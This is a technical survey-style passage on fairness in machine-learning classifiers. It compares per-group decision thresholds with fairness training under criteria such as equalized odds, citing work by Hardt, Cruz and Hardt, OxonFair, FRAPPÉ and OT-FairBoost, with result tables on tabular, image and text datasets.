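Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, which a fixed threshold for each group can always achieve if the ROC curves have no jumps. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well, and here group 1's curve lies below group 0's everywhere except at the ends. No threshold gives group 1 a 20% false positive rate and an 80% true positive rate, so the bank has to bring group 0 down to a point that group 1 can reach. It can keep group 0's threshold at 0.5 and refuse a random quarter of the people who pass, which lowers that group's false positive rate to 15% and its true positive rate to 60%.

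Hardt and colleagues do this more generally with a randomised threshold. The bank approves everyone above the higher of two cut-offs, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability. The best rates available under equalized odds are therefore those of whichever group the model predicts worse. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives the bank a reason to improve its predictions for that group. Until the bank does so, group 0 loses and group 1 gains nothing. The bank may also find it hard to explain to an applicant that their loan was decided at random.

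### When thresholds are close to optimal

Let R* be the true probability of repaying, given a person's features and group S. Hardt and colleagues prove that the most accurate rule satisfying equalized odds can always be built from R* and S alone, and that the same holds for any criterion that depends only on decisions, groups and labels. So if a model's score equals R*, fairness training cannot produce a more accurate rule under such a criterion than thresholds set for each group, randomised if necessary.

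Real scores are imperfect, so they also bound the damage. Let d be the largest error in the score's distribution. To find it, take the four combinations of group and label, compare the share of people above each threshold under the model's score with the share under R*, and keep the biggest difference. Then

error rate with thresholds ≤ best possible error rate under equalized odds + 2√2 × d

With d = 0.02, adjusting the thresholds is at most 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the best fair rule. This bound is loose, since the methods in the benchmark experiments often differ by a point or two. The theorem explains why thresholds should do well when the score is good, but it doesn't show which method works best on a given dataset.

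### Where the theorem fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases where correcting a model after training does very badly. Two yes-or-no inputs, the group S and a feature X, both predict the label, but S predicts it slightly better. If S matches the label 90% of the time and X matches it 80% of the time, the applicants look like this.

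| Group S | Feature X | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 13% | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 13% | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 3% |

A model trained only to make the most accurate yes-or-no decision approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, and is wrong about 10% of people. Because its decision is identical to group membership, post-processing can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same chance of approval, which is wrong half the time. Approving people based on X alone also satisfies equalized odds but is wrong only 20% of the time.

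The failure disappears if the model outputs the probabilities in the last column. Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 then reproduce the decision based on X. Woodworth and colleagues note that the theorem extends to models trained with any strictly convex loss, which includes cross-entropy, so this example is less of a concern for ordinary neural networks than for classifiers trained on the hinge loss.

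Their other example is harder to dismiss. Suppose the model may use only one input, as a very sparse linear model would. Even with squared loss, training selects S, and adjusting the thresholds afterwards again can't recover X. The best adjustment has a squared loss of 0.25, no better than a constant guess, while a fair model that uses X has a loss of 0.16. A milder version of this could happen whenever a model is too small or too heavily regularised to learn everything useful.

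Woodworth and colleagues conclude that a developer should impose fairness during training on half the data, then correct any remaining unfairness using the other half. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reports a test of a similar combination on two tabular datasets, using an in-processing method until the equalized odds gap fell to a preset level and post-processing after that. The combination was occasionally slightly better than either method alone, but its results usually fell between the two.

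### Unprocessing

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) investigate whether such cases occur in real data. They argue that earlier comparisons made two mistakes.

One was to compare methods built on different underlying models. If a paper applies thresholds to a logistic regression and its own fairness method to boosted trees, the trees may win simply because they predict better. (Boosted trees, also called gradient boosting machines, add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.)

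The other mistake was to compare the methods at different levels of fairness. The usual threshold software enforces exactly equal error rates, while a network trained with a penalty typically keeps some gap. A method that keeps a gap of 0.04 and beats thresholds by half a point of accuracy may be more accurate only because of that gap. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. Allowing even a small gap can help a lot. In their illustration, a permitted gap of 0.05 removes the need for randomized decisions.

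Unprocessing deals with the first mistake by taking a fairness-trained model and picking the group thresholds that maximise accuracy, with no fairness constraint. Suppose fairness training has only lowered group 0's scores by 0.1. A threshold of 0.4 for that group and 0.5 for the other undoes the shift and recovers the decisions of an unconstrained model. If training has instead destroyed useful information, no pair of thresholds can recover it, and accuracy stays low. Accuracy after unprocessing therefore measures the quality of a model's underlying scores, which makes any two models comparable.

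Cruz and Hardt combined four kinds of model (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods, two pre-processing and three in-processing. Including the four models without any fairness method, this made 20 algorithms. They trained each one 50 times with random settings in each of 11 scenarios, for 1,000 models per scenario and 11,000 in total. Ten scenarios came from five American Community Survey datasets, each used once with four racial groups and once with two, and the other came from a medical survey.

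In each scenario they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and kept the most accurate one. They then set that model's thresholds for each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01, and compared the resulting curve with the 1,000 original models on test data.

The threshold-adjustment curve matched or beat every model in every scenario, within 95% confidence intervals. The in-processing methods did better than the pre-processing ones. Exponentiated gradient, a reweighting method, took about ten times as long to train as the boosted trees it was built on, while computing the thresholds usually took a few seconds. FairGBM, which builds the fairness constraint into boosted trees, added little training time.

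### How far the result reaches

Some of the winning models were trained with fairness methods. With four racial groups, an ordinary boosted-tree model was best on two of the five survey tasks. Boosted trees trained on data altered by a pre-processing method were best on two others, and grid search, an in-processing method, produced the best model on the fifth. Cruz and Hardt reason that in the last three cases the fairness method must have found better scores, since unprocessing removes its other effects. The slower methods may also have benefited from using much more computation. The result therefore supports setting thresholds on the best score available, but it doesn't show that training for fairness never helps.

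Some of the scenarios were also easy. When only the two largest racial groups were included, even the most accurate unconstrained model had an equalized odds gap below 0.1 on four of the five survey tasks, and below 0.01 on two. The medical dataset has 49,075 records, and its confidence intervals were so wide that a match there is weaker evidence than on the other datasets.

The bigger limits concern what the experiment left out:

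- None of the three families compared in the preceding sections took part. The in-processing methods were exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM, and there was no gap penalty, independence penalty or adversary.
- The data were all tabular. Boosted trees supplied the winning score on every survey task, and they probably come close to the true probabilities on tables of this kind, which is the condition the theorem asks for.
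- The only fairness definition was equalized odds, and the only sensitive attribute was race.
- The thresholds need S for every person at decision time.

The theorem covers every possible rule, which gives some reason to expect the result to carry over to the three families. But the theorem depends on how close the score is to the true probabilities, and a deep network trained on photographs may be much further off than boosted trees are on census records.

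### Thresholds on images and text

Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested thresholds on deep networks in *OxonFair*. They train a network with one output for the task and another that predicts the group, then search for the best threshold for each predicted group on held-out validation data. Both outputs are linear functions of the same last layer of features, so subtracting a multiple of the group output from the task output gives a single linear output. The final network is therefore the same size as an ordinary one, and it never receives S as an input. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues used the same method to show that fairness-trained networks were already inferring sex or race, whereas Delaney, Fu and colleagues deliberately train the network to predict the group.

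Using held-out data matters as much as adjusting the thresholds. A decision tree with default settings memorised the Adult training data, so Fairlearn's in-processing method had nothing to correct, and the equal opportunity gap on test data was 8.8 points. With thresholds chosen on validation data, the gap was 1.1 points at the same test accuracy of 81%.

On CelebA, Delaney and colleagues trained image networks to predict many labels at once, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The table shows results for the two harder sets of labels, those related to sex and those that annotators applied inconsistently. Each cell gives accuracy, then the equal opportunity gap in points.

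| Method | Labels related to sex | Inconsistent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 86.7%, 26.4 | 83.0%, 21.9 |
| Adversary | 86.1%, 25.0 | 82.5%, 29.1 |
| Separate output for each sex | 85.6%, 6.5 | 82.3%, 17.2 |
| Thresholds by predicted sex | 85.8%, 3.9 | 82.1%, 2.4 |

Adjusting the thresholds closed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by about a point. The adversary barely narrowed the gap on one set of labels and widened it on the other, consistent with the poor record of adversaries trained from scratch. This is the clearest evidence that Cruz and Hardt's result extends beyond tabular data. However, the toolkit's developers ran the comparison, and it did not include a gap penalty or HSIC on these harder labels.

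The text experiments do include penalties, and there the result is closer. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to detect hate speech on Twitter, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and toxic comments in Jigsaw, with religion as the sensitive attribute. F₁ is a better guide than accuracy here because positives are rare. It combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Each cell gives F₁, then the equal opportunity gap.

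| Method | Twitter, sex | Jigsaw, religion |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 40.8, 21.4 | 42.1, 7.3 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 37.2, 17.9 | 44.5, 3.7 |
| Equal opportunity penalty | 32.0, 13.2 | 41.1, 4.6 |
| Thresholds tuned for accuracy | 34.1, 8.5 | 33.7, 2.4 |
| Thresholds tuned for F₁ | 44.6, 2.1 | 44.4, 3.8 |

On Twitter, thresholds tuned for F₁ were clearly best on both measures, though their plain accuracy was about five points below the unconstrained model's. On Jigsaw, they tied with the demographic parity penalty, and the thresholds with the smallest gap had by far the lowest F₁. Delaney and colleagues had set a target gap of under 5 points on validation data, but the accuracy-tuned thresholds missed it on the Twitter test set. Using people's true groups instead of predicted ones did not reliably help, so Delaney and colleagues attribute the miss to the small number of positive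 examples.

Yang and Sun (2024), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models*, compared 13 methods on three datasets and found post-processing clearly the worst. This doesn't weaken the case for adjusting thresholds, because all three of their post-processing methods edit the image instead. Two add a learned pattern to each photograph, as a patch or a border, and the other alters the image slightly so that the network can't detect the sensitive attribute.

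### When thresholds are not available

A lender that is not allowed to ask about race could predict it instead, but the legal doubts about separate thresholds would remain. Delaney and colleagues call their method a form of positive discrimination based on perceived characteristics and warn that it may be inappropriate in many settings. Accuracy can also suffer. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) presents a method that works with or without S and reports that the results were usually fairer with S.

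The same work also points out that fairness at one cut-off doesn't carry over to another, so a bank that decides to approve fewer people has to redo the post-processing. A model whose score distributions match across groups doesn't have this problem. Separate thresholds for each group also make little sense for a continuous attribute such as age.

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, get around some of these limits by moving the penalty out of training. They leave the trained model f alone and learn a small correction T, which is a function of the features:

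fair score = f(x) + T(x)

For classification, the sum is over logits. T minimises the distance between the corrected and original outputs, plus λ times any fairness penalty a developer might have used in training. Because T depends on x, S isn't needed for new applicants.

For linear and logistic regression, this gives exactly the model that training with the penalty would have given. The accuracy loss of such a model can be written as F(θ) − θ · G, where θ is the list of weights, F is a convex function and G is a fixed summary of the training data. The unconstrained weights θ₀ sit where the slope of this loss is zero, so the slope of F at θ₀ equals G. The distance that Ţifrea and colleagues use is

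F(θ) − F(θ₀) − G · (θ − θ₀)

This is the accuracy loss plus a constant, since θ₀ never changes. Adding the same penalty to either loss therefore gives the same solution at every λ, and the same trade-off curve.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the experiments suggest that the equivalence roughly holds for small ones. Ţifrea and colleagues converted several in-processing methods into corrections applied after training. One was MinDiff, whose penalty is based on the maximum mean discrepancy and is therefore closely related to HSIC. When they applied a linear correction to a three-layer network, the trade-off curves were about the same as those from training with the penalty. On Adult, producing the whole MinDiff curve took 11.7 minutes with the correction, compared with 85.4 minutes when training with the penalty.

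*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a similar "fairness adjuster" and reports that it matched in-processing almost exactly. If both results hold up, a developer could get much of a fairness penalty's effect on a small model by applying a correction after training.

When few people's groups were known, correcting the model in a separate step worked better than fairness training. MinDiff overfitted its penalty to the small labelled sample, and stopping early to prevent that left the predictions underfitted. MinDiff had trouble beating a baseline that gives a random share of people the favourable outcome. The two-step method kept both the gap and the error low, because the base model could still learn from everyone.

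This correction is open to the objection that Lipton and colleagues raised against models trained to be fair without S. On Adult, the correction was correlated with sex and, within each sex, with marital status and family relationship. Ţifrea and colleagues count the second correlation as a strength, since these features help predict income. But an applicant could complain that the bank adjusted her score because she is married.

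### A recent claim for in-processing

Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026), in *OT-FairBoost*, state that post-processing is "in general suboptimal" compared with methods that adapt the model during training. Their own method, for boosted trees, sorts each group's scores, pairs each score with its counterpart in the other group, and penalises the squared differences (the squared Wasserstein-2 distance) during training.

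Their strongest post-processing competitor, W2Post, needs S to move both groups' scores to a shared distribution. The table gives a combined mark, weighted three-quarters on predictive performance and one-quarter on fairness, where higher is better.

| Task, with demographic parity as the goal | OT-FairBoost | W2Post |
|---|---|---|
| Income in Tennessee, by sex | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 80.7 ± 0.7 |
| Income in Tennessee, by ethnicity | 81.2 ± 0.6 | 79.0 ± 0.7 |
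| Crime rates, by share of Black residents | 89.7 ± 0.9 | 89.1 ± 0.6 |
| Job advertisements, by gender | 28.03 ± 0.22 | 27.90 ± 0.17 |

Only the result for ethnicity is clearly outside the noise. For income by sex, W2Post removed the whole approval gap while OT-FairBoost left 1.4 points, and which method comes out ahead depends on how performance and fairness are weighted. If they counted equally, W2Post would score 87.15 and OT-FairBoost 87.10. W2Post's task was also harder, because it equalises the entire score distribution and the performance measure rewards good ranking across all of it.

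Shilova and colleagues did not compare their method with any post-processing method for equalized odds, the definition that Cruz and Hardt tested. Their figures do support the claim that a developer who can't use S at decision time can get about as good a trade-off from boosted trees as W2Post gets with S.
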